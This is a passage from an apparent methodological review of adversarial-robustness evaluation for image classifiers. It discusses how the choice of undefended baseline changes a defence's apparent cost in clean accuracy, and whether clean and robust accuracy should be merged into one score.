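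The choice of reference can also determine whether a defence appears to lower or raise clean accuracy. Levi and Kontorovich's undefended network reached 95.43%, so their λ = 0.1 network, at 96.81%, appears to have gained 1.4 points from the defence, and their λ = 1 network appears to have lost only 0.4. VanillaBench lists 96.0% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10, which is slightly smaller than their network. Against that figure, the λ = 1 network lost 1.0 point. The fairest reference would be an undefended network with the same architecture, training data and length of training, tuned as carefully as the defended one.

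### Whether to use a single score

Bunzel reports accuracy cost and robust accuracy separately, and argues that any single score hides information because the trade-off has two dimensions. The 78% and 70% models support this view. Both have a harmonic mean of 52.5, even though the 70% model makes 8 more mistakes per 100 ordinary images.

The case for a single score is that people eventually have to choose one model. Nurlanov and colleagues use their score to pick a setting from the curve of possible settings, and Devaguptapu and colleagues note that users can adjust the weight to their needs. A score also makes it harder to advertise a model on its better number alone. This argument is reasonable when the weight is based on the intended use, such as an estimate of how many inputs attackers will alter and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

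Research papers rarely have such an estimate, and without one, small differences in a general-purpose score mean little. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues rank twelve CIFAR-10 models by both the arithmetic and the harmonic mean, to three decimal places. The KD+SWA method ranks second by the arithmetic mean and fourth by the harmonic mean. Only 0.2 points separate second place from fourth on the harmonic mean, which is less than the standard error of those models' robust accuracies. But the paper also gives each model's clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, so readers can apply their own weights.
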